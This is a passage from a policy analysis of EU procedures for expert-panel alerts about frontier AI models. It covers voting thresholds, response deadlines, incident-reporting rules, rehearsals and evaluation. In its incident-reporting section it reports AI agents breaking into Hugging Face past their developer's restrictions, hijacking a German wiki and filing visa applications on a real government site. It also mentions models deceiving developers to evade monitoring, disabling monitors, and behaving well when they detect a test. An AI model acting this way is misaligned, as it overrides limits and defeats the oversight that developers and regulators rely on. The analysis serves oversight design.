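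Holidays can make the limit unrealistically short. The response to an alert that arrived on Monday 21 December 2026 would be due on Monday 4 January 2027. The Commission normally closes between Christmas Eve and New Year's Day, so officials would have about three working days. They would be strongly tempted to ask a question just to gain time.

The AI Office must decide within the two weeks whether to launch a measure, but it does not have to begin the measure in that time. The regulation sets no time limit for that stage, so the office could decide on day 14 to evaluate a model and start the tests two months later. It would help if each decision had to state when the measure would begin and when the office expected results.

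### The European Systemic Risk Board's record

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) has used act or explain since before any AI body existed. The duty applies to its recommendations but not to its warnings. Each recommendation includes a timetable, and the governments or supervisors that receive it must report what they have done and justify any inaction. The ESRB grades their replies on a scale from fully compliant to non-compliant and judges whether any explanation for inaction is adequate. If it is not satisfied, it can tell the Council of the EU, where national ministers meet, but it cannot fine anyone or impose the measure itself.

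When the ESRB followed up its early recommendations on foreign-currency loans and on the powers of national authorities, it graded most countries fully or largely compliant. But the grades rely heavily on what countries report about themselves, and they measure whether a country adopted the recommended rules, not whether its banks became safer. In 2019 the ESRB also extended several deadlines in its 2016 recommendation on property data because countries needed more time.

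The ESRB's housing warnings show what can happen when a warning does not require an answer. In November 2016 the ESRB warned eight countries about risks in their housing markets. In 2019 it concluded that six of them (Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden) had still not done enough, and sent them recommendations. Of the other two, Austria received a recommendation after a further review in 2021, and the United Kingdom never received one.

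Seven of the eight countries therefore needed a stronger message three to five years later. This is a discouraging precedent for the AI Office's power to close an alert without giving reasons, and evidence about a frontier model would be of little use after three years. The delay does not prove that an act-or-explain duty would have worked faster, since several of the countries had tightened their rules after 2016 and low interest rates kept pushing house prices up.

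An act-or-explain duty would add little work for the AI Office, because officials who have examined an alert properly already know why they are closing it. The main risk is that they would send the same vague paragraph every time. The rules could require them to respond to each of the alert's main claims and to say what new evidence would change their minds. Someone other than the panel should judge whether the reasons are adequate, because the panel would otherwise be judging a reply to its own argument. The AI Board, made up of member state representatives, could do this.

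### Why more warnings can mean slower answers

A deadline does not give an office the staff to meet it. A simple queue shows how quickly delays can grow. Suppose the AI Office handles alerts one at a time in order of arrival and can complete an average of 3 a month. Alerts arrive at random, and some take much longer to handle than others. If *a* alerts arrive in an average month, the standard formula for the average time from arrival to decision is

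1 / (3 − *a*) months.

With one alert a month, the average time is 1/2, or half a month. With 2.5 alerts a month, it is 1/0.5, or two months. The average time quadruples with only 2.5 times as many alerts because new alerts now usually arrive while the office is still busy with old ones.

| Alerts per month | Share of the office's capacity | Average time to a decision | Alerts that take longer than two weeks |
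|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | Half a month | 40% |
| 2 | 67% | 1 month | 63% |
| 2.5 | 83% | 2 months | 79% |
| 2.9 | 97% | 10 months | 96% |

Even at one alert a month, the office would miss a two-week limit 40% of the time. To meet it for 95% of alerts, the office would need the capacity to complete about 7.5 alerts a month if one arrives each month, or 9 if 2.5 arrive. Most of that capacity would be spare in a normal week, so the staff would need other work they could interrupt, such as routine tests of new models.

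If every alert took the same amount of work, the average time at 2.5 alerts a month would be about 1.2 months instead of two. But real alerts would probably arrive in clusters, since one incident can raise the same questions about several companies' models, and clusters make queues longer.

The queue is a reason to be cautious about the low voting thresholds discussed earlier. If a lower threshold raised the number of alerts from one to 2.5 a month, the panel would miss fewer dangers, but officials would take longer to respond to every alert. Extra staff can offset this delay. At 2.5 alerts a month, raising the office's capacity from 3 to 4 alerts a month would cut the average response time from two months to 20 days.

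Putting urgent alerts first also helps. Suppose one alert in five is urgent and officials drop other work when one arrives. At 2.5 alerts a month, urgent alerts would take 12 days on average, and the rest would take 2.4 months instead of two. Panel members would be tempted to call every alert urgent, so the panel might need a separate vote on urgency.

The AI Office was short of staff before its enforcement powers began. The chairs who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for AI companies, wrote in 2025 that the office's safety unit should grow to 100 people. They also found that officials were constantly meeting urgent deadlines and that nobody had the job of following developments at the frontier. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the unit had 36 people in August 2026 and that critics were still complaining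 in October about the pace and resourcing of enforcement. Another deadline could therefore take time away from the monitoring that would let the office spot dangers without an alert.

Officials could still close alerts unread, because an automatic inquiry would apply only to alerts still open at the deadline. The inquiries would also add work if officials had to design each one from scratch. The panel could reduce that work by including in each alert a draft letter to the provider, which the office could send unchanged.

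### Do deadlines make decisions worse?

The best-known evidence on deadlines comes from drug regulation. The FDA has had review targets since 1992, and its target for priority drugs is six months. KFF Health News reported that the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

*Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. A drug counted as having a severe safety problem if it later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the FDA's strongest. In the original study, 14% of drugs approved just before a deadline had such a problem, compared with 3% of the others.

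The FDA found mistakes in the data, and Carpenter published corrected figures a few months later. The corrected rates were 15% of 88 drugs and 5% of 226, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black box warnings but said many were also missing from the FDA's own records.

The corrected percentages correspond to about 13 drugs with problems in the first group and 11 in the second. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap between the rates. But if four of the 13 problems had belonged to drugs in the second group, the rates would have been 10% and 7%, and chance could easily explain the difference. The researchers and the FDA disagreed about roughly that many warnings, so the finding depends heavily on how accurate the records are.

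The dispute continued after Carpenter and other colleagues published a follow-up in 2012. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli objected that the follow-up contained clear errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. With cleaned data and additional variables, they found that the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had also written the agency's published reply to the first study, so neither side was neutral.

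One alternative explanation is that difficult drugs take longer to review. Reviewers can approve a simple drug early but need all the available time for one with worrying side effects. Drugs approved just before the deadline would then have more problems even if nobody had rushed. The evidence is therefore suggestive at best. It must also be weighed against the benefit to patients who received useful drugs sooner.

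If rushing does cause mistakes, the AI Office should decide in advance which mistake it would prefer. A rushed official may close an alert about a dangerous model, much as a rushed drug reviewer may let a dangerous product onto the market. Opening an unnecessary inquiry does much less harm, so officials who are still unsure on day 14 should open one. The AI Office could also publish how many days each decision took. If most closures came on the last two days, that would suggest that officials were closing alerts just to meet the deadline.

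### How quickly AI companies must report incidents

AI companies already face deadlines for reporting incidents, some much shorter than the AI Office's own deadlines. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The EU's voluntary Code of Practice sets deadlines in days. California and New York have their own reporting laws.

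| Rule | Type of incident | First report due within | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Applies to signatories |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Applies to signatories |
| EU Code of Practice | Death of a person | 10 days | Applies to signatories |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | Applies to signatories |
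| California's SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | In force since January 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The Code's deadlines run from when a company becomes aware of its model's involvement in an incident, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains. This rule gives more time to companies that monitor their models badly, though a company cannot report what it does not know. After the first report, signatories must send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

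Companies may hesitate to report a serious incident quickly if doing so looks like admitting wrongdoing, so the Code states that a report is not an admission. It also asks companies to keep relevant records before anything goes wrong, because the data may be scattered or overwritten by the time they notice an incident.

A deadline has no effect if the law does not cover the incident. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines whether American state laws covered the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face. California, New York and Illinois use the same four categories to define a "critical safety incident". Three require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth applies when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows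 a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The break-in meets some of these conditions better than others. The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, but it is unclear whether they tried to hide this. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills and had not designed the test to provoke an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena think the condition about catastrophe is the hardest to meet, because the break-in injured nobody and did limited financial damage. Similarly, California officials said that the incident fell below the state's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

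Arnold and Llerena object that a company often needs an investigation to establish deception or a higher risk of catastrophe, although reports are meant to give officials the information to start one. Their criticism also applies to expert panels, because a panel that can see reports only about events that have already caused harm will often be too late to warn, whatever its voting threshold.

OpenAI notified the EU about the Hugging Face incident. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argues that the incident was reportable under the AI Act but that future ones may not be. Whether they are depends largely on the Act's disputed research exemption, which does not cover tests under real-world conditions (MLex, 2026).

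Two other cases show how uneven reporting has been. OpenAI filed a formal EU report about agents that had taken over a German wiki. The incident involved no theft and no demonstrated measurable harm, and TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the Code has no obvious deadline for such cases. But OpenAI had not filed such a report about an incident involving RubyGems, a public store of software packages, when Euractiv asked the Commission in September (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The AI Office still knew about the incident and was in contact with the company.

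In October 2026, the White House's AI task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. The statement followed Anthropic's disclosure that one of its models had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website between May and August. A few days after the statement, an official was still designing the federal reporting process, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Until that process exists, "immediately" is more a target than a legal limit. At the end of November, companies were still deciding how, when and what to report, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

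The Code gives companies less time to report more serious incidents, and this approach would also suit the AI Office's own deadline. The office has two weeks to decide on every alert, even one about a model that has disrupted a power grid, though the company must report that disruption within two days. A two-day limit for alerts about imminent harm would remove this mismatch.

The other useful feature is reporting in stages. Arnold and Llerena suggest that when a full report would interfere with stopping the harm, the law could require only a simple notice, with details to follow once the incident is over. The AI Office could likewise tell the panel within two days whether it was taking emergency steps, and send its full decision and reasons by the end of the two weeks.

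### Publishing a warning to force an answer

An authority may answer faster if the public knows that it has received a warning. Software security provides good evidence for this, because researchers who find a flaw usually tell the company privately and publish later. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) found that public disclosure made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws in widely used software, normally waits 90 days before publishing a flaw, and in early 2020 it reported that companies had fixed 97.7% of the flaws within the deadline.

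A software company has a strong reason to hurry because it knows that attackers will use a published flaw against its customers. The AI Office would face only criticism, which it could easily end by announcing an inquiry and then doing little. Publication is therefore more likely to produce a prompt reply than a thorough investigation.

Publication also makes false alarms more harmful, because a provider can lose customers before anyone checks the alert. Suppose publication adds 4 to the loss from a false alarm that would otherwise lead only to an inquiry. On the earlier scale, *C* rises from 1 to 5 while *L* stays at 50, so the evidence bar rises from 2% to 9%. Members who want more pressure on the AI Office would therefore need stronger evidence before they could warn it.

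Publishing only the alerts that the office fails to answer on time avoids most of this problem. If the office missed its deadline for one alert in ten, the average extra loss would be 0.4, and the bar would rise only to about 2.7%. Officials would still know that any alert they left unanswered would be published. But they could avoid publication by closing alerts without examining them properly, so this rule works best with a duty to give reasons.

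Some alerts should stay confidential even after the AI Office misses its deadline, because attackers would learn from them how to misuse a model. The panel could then publish only the date of the alert, the general type of danger and the fact that the Office had not answered. Readers might still guess the company, because there are so few frontier providers. The panel should therefore give the provider a few days to object before publishing anything.

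The EU's rules may already allow some publication. The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations unless they would reveal trade secrets or other protected information. It does not have to publish alerts. The panel could therefore write a general opinion about a type of danger while its alert about a particular model stayed confidential. Its members would still be bound by confidentiality, and the AI Office would not have to answer the opinion.

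## Assembling and testing a complete rule

A voting threshold and a deadline that each look sensible may work badly together. With a low threshold, the AI Office can receive more cases than it can answer, and a short deadline is of little use if the panel rarely gets enough votes to trigger it. The comparison below tests three complete rules on the same cases. All the inputs are assumptions, so the ranking of the rules is more informative than the totals.

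### Three rules for a panel of 60

- Rule A requires 31 votes for a warning. The AI Office has two weeks to decide, and the clock restarts if it asks a question. This is close to the EU's present rule.
- Rule B requires 40 votes and has the same clock.
- Rule C has two stages. Twenty votes open an inquiry, which the AI Office must answer within 72 hours. Thirty-one votes issue a formal warning, which it must decide on within two weeks, with no restarts.

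As before, each member votes yes on 60% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones, and 2% of the models that come to a vote are dangerous. Under rules A and B, the AI Office asks one question about half of the alerts. As calculated earlier, alerts with a question take 35 days and the others take 14, so the average is 24.5 days.

The comparison treats members' votes first as independent and then as correlated at 0.2. For the correlated case it uses a *beta-binomial model*, which is more exact than the earlier shortcut of replacing 60 experts with five. In this model, some dangerous models alarm nearly every member while others fool most of them. Each AI model has its own probability of getting a yes vote, which comes from a beta distribution, and members then vote independently with that probability. The chance of exactly *k* yes votes is

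C(60, *k*) × B(*k* + *α*, 60 − *k* + *β*) / B(*α*, *β*),

where B is the beta function. For an average yes rate *m* and a correlation *ρ*, *α* is *m*(1 − *ρ*)/*ρ* and *β* is (1 − *m*)(1 − *ρ*)/*ρ*. That gives 2.4 and 1.6 for dangerous models, and 0.8 and 3.2 for safe ones.

| Rule | Missed, independent votes | Missed, correlated votes | False alarms, independent votes | False alarms, correlated votes | Average days from vote to decision |
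|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (31 votes) | 7.5% | 34% | Almost none | 8% | 24.5 |
| B (40 votes) | 82% | 56% | Almost none | 3% | 24.5 |
| C, inquiry (20 votes) | 0.001% | 14% | 1.1% | 22% | 3 |
| C, formal warning (31 votes) | 7.5% | 34% | Almost none | 8% | 14 |

Correlation makes rule B miss fewer dangerous models, because the ones that alarm nearly all the experts easily reach 40 votes. It makes the other two rules worse on both kinds of error.

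### What each rule costs

To compare the rules on one scale, suppose that a dangerous model does 0.5 units of harm a day for 100 days, or 50 in total. A formal warning stops the harm on the day the AI Office decides, and an inquiry halves the daily harm from the day the office answers. A false inquiry counts as 1 unit of harm. A false formal warning counts as 3 on average, the figure used earlier for an alert that leads to a mistaken withdrawal one time in ten.

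Under rule A with correlated votes, a dangerous model has a 66% chance of triggering an alert, in which case it does harm of 12.25 before the AI Office decides. Without an alert, it does the full 50. The average harm is 25.2 per dangerous model, or 504 for the 20 dangerous models in every 1,000. The panel also issues false alerts about 79 of the 980 safe models, which adds 237 and brings the total to 741.

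The table gives the total loss per 1,000 models under different conditions. All 60 members vote unless it says otherwise.

| Conditions | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C | No warnings at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, 0.5% dangerous | 75 | 216 | 40 | 250 |
| Independent, 2% dangerous | 301 | 865 | 128 | 1,000 |
| Independent, 10% dangerous | 1,507 | 4,326 | 595 | 5,000 |
| Independent, 2% dangerous, 48 voting | 765 | 1,000 | 383 | 1,000 |
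| Correlated, 0.5% dangerous | 367 | 245 | 459 | 250 |
| Correlated, 2% dangerous | 741 | 745 | 677 | 1,000 |
| Correlated, 10% dangerous | 2,738 | 3,410 | 1,843 | 5,000 |
| Correlated, 2% dangerous, 48 voting | 738 | 866 | 627 | 1,000 |

Rule C ranks first, A second and B last in seven of the eight rows, though A and B are nearly tied in one of them. The order reverses in the eighth row, where votes are correlated and only one model in 200 is dangerous. In that row, rule C opens about 228 inquiries per 1,000 models, and only four of those inquiries concern dangerous models. Rule B does best, but it is barely better than having no panel. With correlated votes and full attendance, rule C is the best of the three only if more than about 1.6% of the models are dangerous.

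A panel can raise that share by voting only on models that have already failed a test or been involved in an incident. In the earlier example, one failed test raised the probability of danger from 2% to 15.5%. But the votes would then add less information, because members would partly be repeating the test result.

Most of rule C's advantage over rule A in the correlated case comes from the time limit. If rule A kept its 31-vote threshold but had a fixed two-week limit, its loss at a 2% base rate would fall from 741 to 672, slightly below rule C's 677. Opening an inquiry at 20 votes catches more dangerous models, but false inquiries cancel the gain. When votes are correlated, a safe model is slightly more likely than a dangerous one to get exactly 20 yes votes. Requiring 25 votes for an inquiry would reduce rule C's loss to 640, and would also help a little if votes were independent. The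 20-vote inquiry is more useful when only 48 members vote, because more dangerous models then fall short of 31 votes.

Whether rule C beats rule A also depends on how much harm inquiries prevent. If they prevented less than about a quarter of the remaining harm, rule A would do better in the correlated case at a 2% base rate. In the same correlated case, rule C sends the AI Office more than two and a half times as many cases as rule A, and such an increase can quickly lengthen delays, as the earlier queue example showed. If inquiries took two weeks to open instead of meeting the 72-hour limit, rule C's loss would rise only to 725.

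A designer could reasonably start by setting the response deadline, which helps under every assumption tested here. The designer should wait to set the voting threshold for an inquiry until the panel knows more about how its members vote.

### What rehearsals reveal

A panel will learn little from real cases for years. If it issued ten alerts and investigators confirmed three, the true share of correct alerts could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. Public health has the same problem. *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems' Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* describes the rarity of large emergencies as a barrier to gathering data on how well responses work. Health agencies therefore practice with invented emergencies, and governments have begun to do the same for AI.

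*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 participants played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed frontier model, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second round, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, so the officials lost the leverage they had over a single developer.

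Without agreed thresholds for a national crisis, participants spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also could not independently assess the model and had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them. An expert panel could provide an independent assessment, but only if it could get evidence from someone other than the developer.

The American research institute RAND, which was involved in the European exercises, has run many others. Girven counts 52 two-hour runs of nine crisis scenarios about artificial general intelligence (AGI). In one scenario, rogue AI agents launched a global cyberattack and participants advised the US president. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) found that participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an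 AI agent. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) found that the advice in another scenario depended on how much time participants thought they had. A panel's draft warning should therefore state who or what the experts think caused the danger, how sure they are, and how soon the harm could occur.

Health exercises have exposed similar confusion about who decides. *Simulation exercises and after action reviews* (Copper, Mayigane and colleagues, 2020) covers reports from 56 exercises and 42 reviews of real events, all supported by the WHO. The lack of a unified system of command and decision-making was among the main problems in both. In Britain, the 17 local emergency forums in Exercise Solaris, a discussion exercise about a pandemic, asked for clarity on which agencies lead decisions, according to The MJ's *Pandemic pandemonium*.

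Exercises and real events turned up the same kind of problem, which is encouraging. But the WHO received reports on fewer than half of the 117 exercises it had supported, and the unreported ones may have gone differently. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 15 studies, finds that most described their methods poorly, and notes that few researchers have examined whether exercises improve performance in real emergencies. Rehearsals are therefore better evidence of where a procedure breaks down than of how well it will work in a crisis.

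### Designing a rehearsal for an expert panel

Chambers and colleagues advise giving each exercise one main aim, because several aims can conflict. An AI panel should therefore hold separate rehearsals to test how well its members judge evidence and how fast the procedure moves.

To test members' judgement, the organisers would invent models, decide which ones are dangerous, and then write incident reports and test results for them. Members would vote on these as usual. Their votes would provide the first estimates of the two voting rates assumed in the comparison above.

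The number of cases matters more than the number of voters. With a correlation of 0.2 between votes, ten dangerous cases would measure the panel's average yes rate only to within about 14 percentage points either way, even if 60 people voted on each. The same cases would show quite quickly whether votes are correlated, because the share voting yes would have a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points between equally difficult cases if the correlation were 0.2, compared with only about six if members judged independently.

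Invented cases may be easier than real ones, because someone chose which clues to include. To make them harder, the organisers could have one team write the cases and another remove the obvious clues. Chambers and colleagues recommend realistic scenarios with some ambiguity. Some of the studies they reviewed also advise naming real organisations, but an AI panel should invent the provider, because a leaked draft about a real company would be a false alarm.

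A timing rehearsal should start without notice and run in real time, ideally during a holiday period. The AI Office should take part, with a volunteer playing the provider, and someone should record when each step begins and ends.

| Link in the chain | When the clock stops | Problem to look for |
|---|---|---|
| First sign to proposal | A member circulates a draft | Nobody has time to write it |
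| Proposal to evidence | The rapporteur can open the documents | Nobody knows who appoints the rapporteur |
| Evidence to vote | The last ballot arrives | Too few members reply |
| Vote to complete alert | The AI Office confirms that nothing is missing | Nobody has authority to answer questions |
| Complete alert to decision | The panel receives the decision | The responsible official is away |
| Decision to measure | The provider receives an instruction | The letter still needs a signature |

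During the rehearsal, members should face specific decisions with time limits, such as whether to ask for a pause before a release planned for Friday. Chambers and colleagues found support for using this kind of decision in health exercises and for holding two discussions afterwards. The first is for participants' immediate reactions, and the second, a few weeks later, is for returning to the problems.

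Rehearsals only help if someone acts on the results. Copper and colleagues call implementing recommendations a persistent challenge. The WHO wants countries to review real events within three months, but half of the reviews with a known date took place more than 125 days after the event. After Exercise Pegasus, a national pandemic exercise in autumn 2025, the UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* used early findings but put the full report off until winter 2026. A year would be much too long for an AI panel to wait. It could publish a short list of failures within a month, with a deadline for fixing each one and the name of the person responsible.

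The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* call for a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, with a public report. Members of the EU's AI panel serve two-year terms, so if it rehearsed only every three years, some would never take part. Two short rehearsals a year would be more useful. The European Commission's account of the panel's November meeting mentions no rehearsal, but it says members were invited to propose topics for future work, so any of them could suggest one.

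### Keeping records that others can check

Each member should record a second probability just before the vote, in addition to the written estimate made before the discussion. The difference between the two shows how far the discussion moved people, and comparing the second with the member's vote shows what evidence bar they are using. Someone who puts the danger at 20% and votes against an inquiry is applying a bar at least ten times as high as the 2% calculated earlier. The chair could point this out without asking anyone to change their view of the model.

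When investigators later establish whether the model was dangerous, the panel can calculate each member's *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability the member gave and the outcome (1 for dangerous, 0 for safe). Lower scores are better. If the model proved dangerous, a member who gave 70% scores 0.09, and one who gave 20% scores 0.64. The panel should average each member's scores over many cases, because a single case is weak evidence of skill. It should also show members only their own scores, because they may become too cautious if colleagues can see them.

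Dissents should go on record too. The secretariat is not required to publish vote counts or dissenting opinions. The panel could publish both after a case ends, without names or confidential details. A dissent is most useful if it predicts something others can check, for example that the provider's fix will pass independent tests.

The European Commission's regulation does not require anyone to record why an alert ended. That omission could ruin the statistics. If a panel withdraws an alert because the provider has fixed the problem, a later reader may count it as a mistake. Every closed alert should therefore carry one of four labels:

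- Investigators confirmed the danger.
- Investigators looked for the danger and did not find it.
- Nobody investigated thoroughly enough to tell.
- The provider changed or replaced the model before anyone could tell.

The panel must also review its rules of procedure at least every two years. If the first review took place after two years, the members with the most experience of the rules could already have left. A first review after one year, with the date and the measures of success fixed in advance, would leave time for changes. The panel should also review the rules after any alert that missed a deadline.

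### Judging a warning that worked

When a warning prevents harm, it also removes the evidence that it was needed. Suppose the panel uses rule A with correlated votes and considers 1,000 models, 20 of them dangerous. It warns correctly about 13, falsely about 79, and misses seven. If every correct warning prevents all visible harm, the public will see 92 warnings without a disaster and seven disasters without a warning, so the panel will appear to have been wrong in all 99 cases even though it stopped most of the danger.

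Near misses are hard to interpret for a related reason. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded that stopping the agents in the OpenAI incident was no assurance that people could control more capable ones, but it did not predict a severe loss of control either. An evaluator should similarly avoid treating a near miss as proof that the model was safe or that it would have caused a catastrophe.

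Independent testers can still check a warning about an AI model after the model is withdrawn, if the provider keeps a copy, whereas in public health nobody can rerun an epidemic without the measures that stopped it. The Commission could require providers to store securely the exact version that prompted the warning. Testers who had not seen the panel's evidence would then examine it in isolation for the danger stated in the alert.

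Even imperfect tests can give a useful total. Suppose they detect 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of safe ones, and that they flag 21% of the 92 models in the example. The share that was really dangerous is then about

(21% − 10%) / (90% − 10%) = 14%,

or 13 models. This recovers the right number, though it does not identify the 13. Testers should mix in models that the panel did not warn about, both to keep the test blind and to estimate how many dangers the panel missed.

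The method fails if the new tests share the old ones' faults, or if the model realises it is being tested and behaves well. It also shows only whether the model had the dangerous ability or tendency. Someone still has to judge whether harm would have followed. For that reason, an alert should make a claim people can test without waiting for a disaster, for example that the model disables its monitor in at least one run in 20. If the model never does so in 500 runs under the same conditions, the alert was probably wrong, even if it seemed sensible at the time.

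Evaluators could also compare models that just reached the threshold with those that just missed it, since 31 votes and 30 votes reflect nearly the same evidence. If the models that missed it later caused more harm, the warnings probably helped. A panel that votes on a few models a year would need decades to collect enough close votes, so using stored copies is more practical.

A warning can prevent harm and still be badly reasoned, and, as explained earlier, a sensible evidence bar can lead to many false alarms. A fair review would therefore check whether about one in ten of the models that the panel gave a 10% chance of being dangerous turned out to be dangerous.

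### A checklist for an existing panel

1. Can one member propose a warning, and can a few members force a vote?
2. How many yes votes does a warning need when a fifth of the members are absent or recused?
3. Does a request for an inquiry need fewer votes than a proposal to withdraw a model?
4. Can the panel get evidence that the provider did not select?
5. What is the longest time the authority can take if it uses every extension, and what happens if it is late?
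6. Must the authority give reasons when it closes a warning?
7. Do members record their probabilities before they vote, and does anyone later check them?
8. When did the panel last rehearse, and which of the problems it found are still unsolved?
9. Does someone keep a copy of each model that prompted a warning, so that independent testers can find out whether the panel was right?
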